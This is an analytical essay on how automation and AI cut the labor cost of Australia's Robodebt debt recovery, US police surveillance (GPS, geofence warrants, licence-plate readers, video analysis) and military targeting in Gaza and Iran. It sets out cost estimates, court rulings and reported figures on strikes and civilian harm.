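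Automation still made the scheme much worse. Without it, the department could not have sent 20,000 letters a week, and its managers might have paid more attention to officers who saw individual cases go wrong. But people who wanted the savings chose to accept weaker evidence. Robodebt saved time largely by not gathering the evidence, whereas a tool that makes calls or sorts files faster can save time without weakening the evidence against anyone.

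### Changes in the law

In 2016, while the scheme was running, Parliament passed a law that removed the six-year time limit on recovering social security debts and let the government stop some debtors from leaving the country. The Commission recommended restoring the time limit.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also called for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under its proposals, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A new or existing body would audit the systems for fairness and usability. In November 2023 the government said it would accept 56 of the Commission's 57 recommendations and spend A$22 million over four years to carry them out, according to InDaily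 Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

Parliament's 2024 changes were more modest than that framework. It amended the Privacy Act. From December 10, 2026, agencies and companies covered by the act must disclose in their privacy policies if they use computer programs for decisions that could significantly affect people, and describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. Parliament also replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with a new body and revived the Administrative Review Council, which advises on how government makes and reviews decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the broader framework in November 2024.

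Disclosing the automation in a privacy policy would probably not have stopped Robodebt, since the government already advertised it openly. Publishing the calculation rules would have been more useful, because anyone who knew benefits law could have spotted the income averaging before the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Neither measure limits how many people an agency may pursue or sets a minimum standard of evidence. Benefits law already set such a standard by requiring the government to use actual fortnightly income, but the government did not follow it for more than four years.

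The scandal has at least made Australians quicker to object. In November 2026, the tax office's letters to employers about unpaid retirement contributions drew comparisons to Robodebt in the press. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that the tax office defended its work and said it had collected A$2.2 billion, but that Treasurer Jim Chalmers confirmed the letters were on hold.

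## Police location tracking and video analysis

Following a suspect around the clock used to take a team of officers, so police saved it for important cases. GPS devices, phone records and roadside cameras now do much of that work for a tiny fraction of the cost, and American police use them for matters as small as a noisy party. Unlike Robodebt, which saved time mainly by skipping a check on the evidence, these tools did replace labor, though most of them were ordinary electronics and databases. AI matters more at a later step, when police search recordings they have no time to watch.

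### What it costs to follow a car

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what federal agents spend to track one person by different methods. They calculated that an FBI agent of average experience cost $50 an hour, based on about $131,000 a year in salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours, and about 2,600 hours of work.

One estimate assumes that following a car through a city without the driver noticing takes five cars with one agent in each, to cover every direction the suspect might take. The team costs $250 an hour in pay and $25 an hour to run the cars.

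GPS tracking requires agents only to install and remove the device. Each task takes one agent an hour while a colleague keeps watch, so the labor comes to four hours, or $200. With a $40 monthly service fee, the total is $240 whether the device runs for a day or for four weeks. Tracking a phone through its carrier takes no fieldwork. In 2009, Sprint charged police $30 a month per phone.

| Method | Labor | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
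|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | Five agents at all times | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | Two agents at all times | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device | Four hours in total | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | None in the field | $30 | $0.04 |

These estimates leave out equipment and the time agents spend studying the results. Sprint was also the cheapest carrier; T-Mobile charged $100 a day, or $4.17 an hour. But no plausible correction would close the 770-fold cost gap between following someone with five cars and tracking them with a GPS device.

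The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use in early 2012. Following that many cars in person would take 15,000 agents on duty at every moment, or about 50,000 agents in total if each worked 50 hours a week. The FBI had only 13,785 agents, so most of this tracking could not have happened without the devices.

The FBI's spending on tracking probably fell, though, even as it tracked far more people, so this was probably not a Jevons paradox. At 36 cents an hour, 3,000 devices cost about as much to run as four covert teams, and it seems very likely that the FBI used to have more than four such teams out at a time.

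### When cost protects privacy

The law professor Harry Surden argued in 2007 that practical obstacles protect privacy much as a law would, by making some conduct impractical. He called these protections structural rights. Because no legislature created them, new technology can remove them without a vote. He advised lawmakers to add a legal obstacle when a practical one disappears.

Several Supreme Court justices reasoned similarly in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant for anything that counts as a search. In the 1980s the Court had let police use radio beepers to follow cars on public roads, because it thought drivers had no privacy there.

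All nine justices agreed that the tracking of Jones was a search. The majority relied on police having physically attached a device to the car, reasoning that would not help a person whom police track by phone records. But five justices also thought that tracking someone for so long invaded privacy in itself. Before computers, Justice Samuel Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Four weeks of constant monitoring would have required a large team, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

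Alito said the tracking had become a search before the four-week mark, but he did not say how long police may track someone before it becomes a search, or how much the monitoring would have cost.

### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani proposed that police should need a warrant when a new surveillance method costs a tenth or less of what the previous one cost, because using it would violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. The rule fits the Court's decisions. Tracking a suspect with a beeper costs about 40% as much as following them with five cars, so the rule would not require a warrant. It would require one for four weeks of GPS tracking, which costs about one three-hundredth as much as using a beeper.

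They admit that the factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary", and by their own figures it can produce odd results. Twelve hours of GPS tracking costs a sixth as much as twelve hours with a beeper, which is less than a tenfold saving, so police would not need a warrant. The saving reaches tenfold at about 21 hours, and it is hard to see why a driver's privacy should begin then.

Whether a method needs a warrant also depends on the baseline. The same twelve hours of GPS tracking is almost 14 times cheaper than using five cars, so it would need a warrant under that comparison. Bankston and Soltani would compare each method with the previous generation of technology, but then two successive methods could each cut the cost fivefold without requiring a warrant, even though together they cut it 25-fold.

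A more basic objection is that the rule punishes police for being efficient. In one of the beeper cases, the Court refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome ordinary improvements and object only to radical increases in police power that come without new legal limits. Their reply is reasonable because police can still use the cheaper method if they get a warrant.

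Requiring a warrant doesn't bring back the old cost. If getting one takes four hours of an agent's time, it adds $200 to a $240 tracking operation, and using five cars would still cost about 420 times as much as the $440 total. A warrant can protect people by making police show a judge evidence, but it does little to limit how many people police track if the evidence is easy to produce.

### Every phone near a bank

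Police can use a geofence warrant when they know where and when a crime happened but not who did it. They draw a boundary on a map, choose a time and demand data on every phone inside. The Congressional Research Service's *Geofence Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that most of these warrants went to Google, whose Location History feature recorded the movements of users who turned it on.

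The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how this worked. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for location data from phones within 150 meters of it during one hour. Google first supplied locations without names. Officers selected some of the phones, and Google provided their locations over two hours, including outside the boundary. Officers then narrowed the list again, and Google named three people. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

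Google reported receiving 982 geofence warrants in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in beSpacific's *Google says geofence warrants make up one-quarter of all US demands*. In an earlier court filing, which the Brennan Center cites, Google reported a 15-fold rise from 2017 to 2018, which would put the 2017 figure at about 65.

These are the best counts available, but they include revised versions of the same warrant and don't show how often Google handed over data. Official records are much less complete. The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021) found only 41 clear geofence warrants in a California state database for 2018 through 2020, while Google counted 3,655 requests from the state. Sealed warrants, vague descriptions and out-of-state agencies may account for part of the difference.

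The rise shows that police will quickly adopt a way to find suspects that takes little labor. It can't be used to estimate an elasticity, because there is no sign that a geofence warrant took less labor in 2020 than in 2018. The rise more likely came from departments learning about the method from each other. There is also no earlier version to compare geofence warrants with, because no number of officers could have determined after the fact who had been near a bank.

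Police also tracked, or tried to track, far more people than there were warrants. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) described a warrant for parts of Albuquerque that covered over 3,000 users, including more than a thousand people at a funeral service. The main suspect was not among them, because he had never turned on Location History. Another warrant covered 25 square miles around Vail and Aspen, with nearly 80 hotels. Google fought both warrants and supplied no data, so they are extreme examples.

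### How geofence warrants to Google ended

Google has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, usually by sending police a letter explaining its constitutional concerns. Police never replied in over 2,500 of these cases.

Most of the warrants that met with a letter went no further, even though answering a letter is a small burden. Some investigators may have found the suspect another way or sent a narrower warrant later, but this still suggests that many of the requests were weak, or at least that police did not think they were worth much more work.

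The practice ended at Google after the company moved location histories from its own servers to users' phones. Google announced the change in December 2023, finished it by July 2025, and says it can no longer answer these warrants. A Google employee told Forbes that the company had made the change explicitly to end them, according to Police Magazine. Apple had never stored such data, and reported only 13 geofence warrants in the first half of 2022 (Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s*).

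The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police need a warrant for long-term location records from phone companies. In June 2026, almost a year after Google had finished, it held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data, even if the data covers only two hours. The Court noted that Location History let police reconstruct people's movements with "no real effort", which resembles the argument from cost. But it refused to make protection depend on how much information police obtain, and it set no price threshold.

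The ruling may not reduce geofence searches much, because police were generally getting warrants already. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid, so lower courts could still impose stricter limits. Many other apps still collect location data, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police could, for example, request data from Starbucks, whose app may record a customer's precise location.

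### Twelve million plate searches

License-plate readers record a car's location without using phone data. A roadside camera photographs every passing car, image-recognition software reads the plate, and the system stores the number with the time and place. Police can later look up a plate with an ordinary database search, and they usually don't need a warrant.

The digital-rights group EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran on Flock Safety's network between December 2024 and October 2025, or roughly 3,000 per agency. Five agents in cars could not do the equivalent of even one of these searches, because the searches cover past locations.

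Police may run many searches for the same person, however. WHRO (2026), a Virginia public broadcaster, found that officers in Norfolk ran nearly 900 searches for a single Mercedes that had hit an officer while fleeing. But one search can cover thousands of agencies' cameras.

The 12 million searches also cover too short a period to show growth. Maryland publishes yearly reports, but their main figures are for equipment. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center (2017) reported 291 plate-reader systems connected to the state's network, and the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center (2020) reported 493 for 2019. Police there gained the means to search more, but the number of systems doesn't show whether they searched more.

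A later EFF study of the logs looked at the reasons officers gave for their searches. It found that the school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether pupils lived in the district. These were over half of the department's plate searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks. Officers at 26 agencies had searched for cars over noise complaints. Several other agencies gave background checks on job applicants as the reason, though one police chief said his investigator had worded the entry badly.

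Before plate readers, a school that doubted a family's address might have paid someone to watch the house. At $50 an hour, four hours of watching would cost $200, and 375 checks would cost $75,000, more than most districts with 6,000 pupils would spend. EFF's examples are good evidence that cheap searches lower the threshold for acting and lead to new uses, although EFF campaigns against plate readers and chose the uses most likely to alarm people. The examples don't show what share of the 12 million searches were trivial.

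Police also used the network to watch political activity. More than 50 agencies together ran hundreds of protest-related searches, according to The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*.

Local cameras can also serve immigration enforcement without new equipment. WHRO (2025) found nearly 3,000 searches containing words such as "ICE", "immigration" or "deportee" in the logs of two Virginia agencies. The searches came from many places because the agencies share cameras. The Warren County Sheriff's Office ran the most of any agency in Virginia, and confirmed this. The count misses searches for which officers entered a vague reason, and it doesn't show how many searches led to an arrest.

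Officers commonly give vague reasons for searches, even where the law requires them to state a reason. Virginia introduced this requirement in July 2025, limited searches to certain kinds of investigation and cut storage to 21 days. The Norfolk officers' reasons included "suspicious" and "123". According to Carscoops (2026), a state commission found that 33 departments had kept data too long, and nearly a third of Virginia's 361 agencies did not answer its mandatory survey. Agencies have had to report their plate-reader data to the state since January 2026, according to Virginia State Police's *CJIS Newsletter January 2026* (2026). These reports may eventually make it possible to track the number of searches from year to year.

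Unlike traffic cameras, plate readers don't lead to a notice in the mail, so they also show whether people object without one. People have objected, and at least 30 cities have ended or canceled contracts since early 2025, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Drivers can learn about the searches from journalists and campaigners who obtain the logs, so individual notice isn't the only way to set off a political reaction. But 30 cities is few compared with the 3,900 agencies that searched the network.

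### Footage that nobody watches

A computer can easily search plate numbers or GPS traces, but video is much harder to use because, until recently, somebody had to watch it. This labor bottleneck remained even after cameras removed the need to have an officer present.

When Spokane, Washington, was deciding what to charge the public for copies of body-camera video, it found that blurring a particular person or object took 11 minutes of staff time for each minute of video. At 76 cents a minute for pay and benefits, that came to $8.36 per minute of video, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank. An hour of video would cost about $500 to blur.

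Watching footage takes less time than blurring it, but is still slow. If 100 officers each record four hours a day, a department would need 50 people working eight-hour shifts to watch all of it once. R Street reports that most body-camera footage is never reviewed.

AI can do this watching. Stateline reports that police use it to search and sort body-camera footage, surveillance video, recorded jail calls, social media and case files. Mark43, which supplies software to more than 300 public safety agencies, sells one tool that drafts police reports from dispatch records and body-camera footage and another that summarizes case files. The company says dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating these tools.

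Flock's cameras let police search for a car by its body style, roof rack or bumper stickers, so they may not need the plate number (SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*). Its AI feature, FreeForm, also accepts written descriptions. Besides making searches faster, this lets police search without already having a particular car in mind, as they would when typing a plate number. A description can return every car that fits it, much as a geofence returned every phone in an area.

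There is little public evidence of how often police use FreeForm. One log from Dunwoody, Georgia, shows 486 FreeForm searches in five months, but they came from an account called "Flock Intelligence". That account does not belong to a police department, according to *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, a page on the activist site Have I Been Flocked.

Face recognition has spread further. Over 3,000 law enforcement agencies use Clearview AI, which compares a photo with 70 billion images, R Street reports. Even if the software falsely matched only one image in a billion, each search would return about 70 wrong images. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence, but a Washington Post investigation found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after AI identified them as suspects.

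Live facial recognition systems check people's faces as they walk by, without an officer deciding to make each check. New Orleans police ran one in the French Quarter without elected officials' knowledge, though the operation has since ended. In late 2025, Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that alert officers to people with outstanding warrants for serious crimes.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects police to put all of this data into one AI model and ask it for the most likely suspect. Officers would then have to work backward to check the answer. Officers who start with a name may look mainly for evidence that fits it.

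EFF argues that AI expands surveillance by reducing the labor needed to process personal data, and it opposes the growing use of AI in immigration enforcement and at the US–Mexico border. The argument fits what happened with GPS devices and plate searches. But the figures for AI tools are counts of customers and stored images, so they can't show how much more footage police or immigration agents now examine.

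### What more searching can achieve

Some of the added searches lead police to criminals they would otherwise have missed. In the Chatrie case, officers had interviewed witnesses and watched surveillance video but still had no suspect after more than three weeks. Flock says its cameras have helped agencies find missing people, connect cases in different places and identify suspects more quickly.

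Evidence that plate readers reduce crime overall is weaker. Vehicle thefts in Virginia fell 26% in the first half of 2025, Cardinal News reports, but they also fell 23% nationwide. The difference of three percentage points could have many causes. A searchable record of cars should help police most in solving cases, which theft figures don't measure.

The strongest argument for AI review of video is that it could expose bad policing. If nobody watches most body-camera footage, misconduct may come to light only when someone complains. Software could check every recording and pick out the ones a supervisor should see. R Street says research on AI systems that assess officers' conduct has found benefits for professionalism, though police unions worry about a "digital supervisor" that micromanages their members. Cheaper blurring would also help the public obtain video. At Spokane's estimated rate,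 blurring a half-hour recording costs about $250, enough to discourage many people from requesting it.

Drafting reports with AI could also free officers for other work. R Street quotes an Oklahoma sergeant who said an AI draft was better than any report he could have written. If officers spend the saved hours on patrol or investigations, police action will increase. That is the purpose of the tool, and it may be welcome in a short-staffed department.

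Digital searches can also leave better records than officers on foot do. A former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to using police databases and Flock cameras to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals. Flock says its permanent logs help to identify such abuse. The logs only help if somebody reads them, and reviewing more than a million searches a month is another job that police departments may not have the staff to do.

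## Military target lists in Gaza and Iran

Like police departments, armies record more video than their people can watch, but on a much larger scale. AI now reviews much of this video, which makes finding targets to bomb far faster. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used AI while striking thousands of targets within weeks. In Gaza, the army also loosened its rules on whom it could attack and how many bystanders it could put at risk, and for some kinds of strike this mattered much more than the software. In Iran, US forces reportedly hit most of the targets on their list within about five months.

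### How a target gets on the list

Militaries follow roughly the same sequence of steps to find and strike targets. The steps below are based on *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from RUSI, a British defense institute, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how a US Army unit adopted AI.

Suppose a drone films a truck stopping at a shed at night. Somebody first has to notice the truck among thousands of hours of video, intercepted calls and satellite images. An analyst then tries to identify it, perhaps by checking whether a phone in the truck belongs to a known fighter, and to determine its exact location. If the evidence is good enough, the shed goes into a target bank, a list of places and people to strike later, or its details go straight to a commander for an immediate strike.

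Planners choose a weapon and a time for each strike and estimate how many civilians it would kill. They may consult a military lawyer, because the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. A commander approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, analysts should check what it hit.

The early steps used to take most of the analysts' time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research group CSIS, quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's main targeting AI program. Cukor said analysts had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Another official described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Much of the data went unseen. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company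 Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

If Cukor's figure is about right, software that did all the gathering would let the same analysts handle 33 times as many targets while spending just as long judging each one. Robodebt, by contrast, sped up mainly by dropping checks. But Cukor's percentages sound like a rough impression, and they leave out the lawyers and commanders who come later in the process.

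Israel's process was slow too, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. Analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

### Running out of targets in Gaza

In earlier wars, Israel's air force hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. In 2019 the army therefore set up a targeting directorate with hundreds of soldiers and analysts to fill a target bank before the next war.

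Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit in 2021, published a book that year arguing that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes a passage in which Sariel imagines 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it.

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army. Kochavi said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that during the war of May 2021, "the machine", an AI system, generated 100 new targets a day.

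The 730-fold increase these figures imply can't be taken at face value. The army struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken over a century to find at 50 a year, so 50 a year can't have been its whole supply. Kochavi may have meant unusually slow years, or only targets that analysts had fully prepared in peacetime. The 100 a day comes from an 11-day war, so it amounts to about 1,100 targets.

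The number of targets Israel struck is a better guide. The totals in this table come from +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, which took the 2023 figure from the army.

| War in Gaza | Length in days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| First 35 days from October 7, 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

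In 2021, Israel used AI to find targets but struck fewer per day than it had without AI in 2012 or 2008–09. Finding targets faster did not by itself lead to more strikes. In 2023 the daily rate roughly tripled, and the army sustained it for five weeks.

AI probably did more than anything else to keep the 2023 bombing campaign in Gaza going. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days of bombing in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. Two people told the Post that the target bank ran low again in 2023, but the army used an AI system called the Gospel to generate hundreds more targets and the bombing continued without a break. The army said on November 2 that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. Some later strikes supported troops in the ground invasion, and the army would have found at least a few of those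 targets without AI.

### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike. A second system, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and neither system fires weapons.

Human Rights Watch believes Lavender uses positive unlabeled learning. The system starts with people the army already suspects of being militants, looks for what their data have in common, and searches for the same traits in everyone else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could changing phones or addresses often. One weakness is that a militant's cousin may share many of these traits, and people in a war zone change phones and addresses for other reasons.

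The Gospel draws on many smaller programs. One of them could search years of satellite images for slight changes in farmland that might mean Hamas had buried a rocket launcher. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

In April 2024, +972 published a second investigation, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

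Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify these claims and that the article did not name any of the officers. The Post later found partial support for them in its own interviews. Its sources said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, reduced this to one when the war began, and in some cases attacked people with no confirmation.

The army rejects this account. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says the system does not produce a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack. It also says an officer must approve every recommendation and that its AI tools have reduced harm to civilians.

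Elliott argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts can be largely true. The army describes what it built the systems to do, while the officers describe how soldiers used them in the first weeks of the war. This is plausible because a database of suspects becomes a list of targets if nobody does the work that should come next.

It remains unclear how much the Gospel does on its own. Noah Sylvia, who wrote both RUSI articles, at first doubted that any army would trust AI to produce finished targets and thought it more likely that software found patterns while people created the targets. After the reports on Lavender, Sylvia still considered the facts disputed but thought the number of strikes made it harder to believe that people were analyzing each target thoroughly. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army had used the systems.

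### Seconds, minutes or hours per check

The reports differ on how long people spent checking each target. One officer told +972 that a check took 20 seconds, while the Post says it could take from three minutes to five hours. Teams may have had different habits, or the officers may have been describing different stages of the process.

The Post also reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the operation around the clock early in the war. Suppose they all worked 12-hour days and did nothing but check the 37,000 people on Lavender's list.

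| Time per person | Total staff time | Time for 300 soldiers to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Under 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | Half a day |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 51 days |

Careful human review would have been the next bottleneck and kept most of the list waiting for weeks, but a quick check was hardly a limit. A person familiar with the systems told the Post that the army first cut the checking work in half, which the person considered acceptable in a war, but that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

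Elliott makes a similar calculation for lawyers. Israel's air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have allowed about 17 minutes of a lawyer's attention per target. Elliott doubts that anyone could make sound legal judgments at that pace, especially in the days after a massacre. The army's spokesperson gave a lower count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, which would allow about 27 minutes per target.

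A former US military lawyer replied that an army in a large war can't have a lawyer look at every file, and that this doesn't show it is careless. Many of the first targets had presumably passed a legal check when they entered the target bank. But a commander can't learn from an old check who is in the building today, so the speed of the opening strikes is still a reason for concern.

### Nine power targets, then 1,329

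The Israeli army uses the term "power targets" for high-rises and public buildings in the middle of cities. Intelligence officers told +972 that the army strikes them mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The army says all its strikes had legitimate military targets.

In the 2021 war, Israel hit nine power targets, all of them high-rises. In the first five days of the war that began in October 2023, it hit 1,329, almost half of all the targets it struck. The rate rose from less than one a day to 266 a day.

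AI can't explain much of this increase, because the army already had it during the 2021 war, when Kochavi's machine produced 100 targets a day and the army used data analysis to strike 450 targets. The software had probably improved by 2023, but hardly enough to find power targets 300 times as fast. High-rises are also easy to find. One former intelligence official told +972 that every building in Gaza has some connection to Hamas, so anyone who wanted a reason to strike a high-rise could find one. A shortage of analysts is therefore unlikely to have kept the number at nine.

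The change was in policy. Under the old rules, the army evacuated a high-rise before destroying it. Soldiers phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched by drone as people left, which took two to three hours. To do this for 266 buildings a day, the army would have had to run 22 to 33 evacuations at once, around the clock. +972 found at least two cases in October 2023 in which residential high-rises collapsed after strikes without warning. The army says it did warn people, including through more than 25,000 live phone conversations.

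The army also changed its rules for strikes on people. On the afternoon of October 7, it authorized mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, the New York Times reported in Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, this allowed strikes on ordinary militants at home with their families, not only when they were alone outside. A former legal adviser to the army told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 had been one civilian for a senior militant. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law, Country News reports.

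The Hamas-led attack in 2023 killed about 1,200 people, and afterward the Israeli government wanted to destroy Hamas instead of deterring it for a few years. So Israel would have bombed Gaza far more heavily than in 2021 even if it had never built the Gospel.

AI probably made a much bigger difference to strikes on junior militants. Israel believed that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, and finding the homes of thousands of them by hand would have taken analysts a very long time. A security official told +972 that the army had not regularly marked junior members' homes in the past. Under the new rules, the army was allowed to target those homes, and it could find them quickly with the software. Either change alone would have added far fewer strikes, so we can't say how many of the added strikes were due to each.

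These added targets were also less valuable by the army's own standards. According to Just Security, Israeli officials told the New York Times that they were now hitting targets they would not previously have considered valuable enough to justify the risk to civilians. One would expect the threshold for an action to fall when it takes less labor, but here commanders ordered the lower threshold.

Some soldiers and others familiar with the army's practices argue that automation enabled the looser rules, since there is little point in permitting strikes on thousands of junior militants unless the army can find them. The timing suggests that this was not the main reason. The army issued its order within hours of the attack, and the shock of that morning is enough to explain the decision.

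### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US military began its own targeting program, Project Maven, in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the US military's data on a single map. In 2024, the command responsible for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. A language model helps users search documents and spot patterns across thousands of detections. In the Iran war, that model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon was by then disputing the terms of Anthropic's contract.

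In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practiced finding targets, choosing among them and firing at dummy ones. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely seen as the most efficient in US history.

This hundredfold saving deserves some caution because Probasco does not publish the measure of performance and relies largely on interviews with people who had built or used the system. Finding dummy targets on a training range is also easier than telling fighters from civilians in a city.

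Army leaders hope to use Maven to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough time to assess a tank in an open field, but not a house.

### Tenfold or double?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. O'Connor (2026) says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they reached 13,000 in one month. These figures give an average of about 340 to 430 targets a day, well below the first day's pace. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran.

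CSIS describes the first day as "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven, while press reports put it at about double the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These can't both be right about the number of targets. If 1,000 targets was double the 2003 figure, the military struck about 500 on the first day of that invasion, long before Maven existed. A tenfold increase would mean that it could have struck only 100 before Maven.

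CSIS gives no earlier count to support its figure. The same article cites an official who credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed, and language models with a further fivefold increase. A team can process each target ten times as fast without the air force dropping ten times as many bombs, so "double" is the better estimate of how much the volume grew. However, that estimate compares two very different wars, and the counts may define a target differently.

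If the exercise is any guide, AI cut the staff needed for targeting by about 99%, yet the number of targets on the first day only doubled. This suggests staff time was not the main limit on opening strikes. Planners can work on the first day's list for months or years before a war, so a shortage of analysts matters less than a shortage of aircraft and missiles. Faster targeting should help more in the following weeks, when the prepared targets are gone and analysts have to find launchers and commanders that keep moving.

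### When the list runs out

By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor attributes this to sources quoted by the news site Axios.

The US military had run short of targets, the problem that Israel set up its targeting directorate to solve. Software can find existing targets faster, but a country has only so many missile sites and command posts. Once analysts have found them all, the list can grow only if the enemy builds more or commanders accept less valuable targets. Israel kept its list full partly by adding the homes of junior militants. No public evidence shows whether the United States lowered its standards in Iran, though its shrinking list may be a sign that it did not.

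Running out of targets did not mean the United States had won. Cooper said US forces had achieved their objectives in less than 40 days, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and ships in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Armies made this mistake before AI, and O'Connor compares Cooper's problem with similar ones in Korea and Afghanistan. With AI, armies can strike more targets before they notice the mistake.

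### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Better evidence on harm to civilians comes from the longer and much less visible US bombing campaign against the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia. The campaign has run for well over a decade, and Project Maven's image recognition arrived at the US base there in December 2017. In Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, the monitoring group Airwars compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results, which The Intercept also published.

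| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported harm to civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average death toll per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which is 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 deaths in the increase came from the higher toll per strike.

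The higher toll per strike could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a single bomb on a crowded house can change the average a lot. The counts are also minimums, since reporters in the country have trouble reaching the places that US aircraft bomb.

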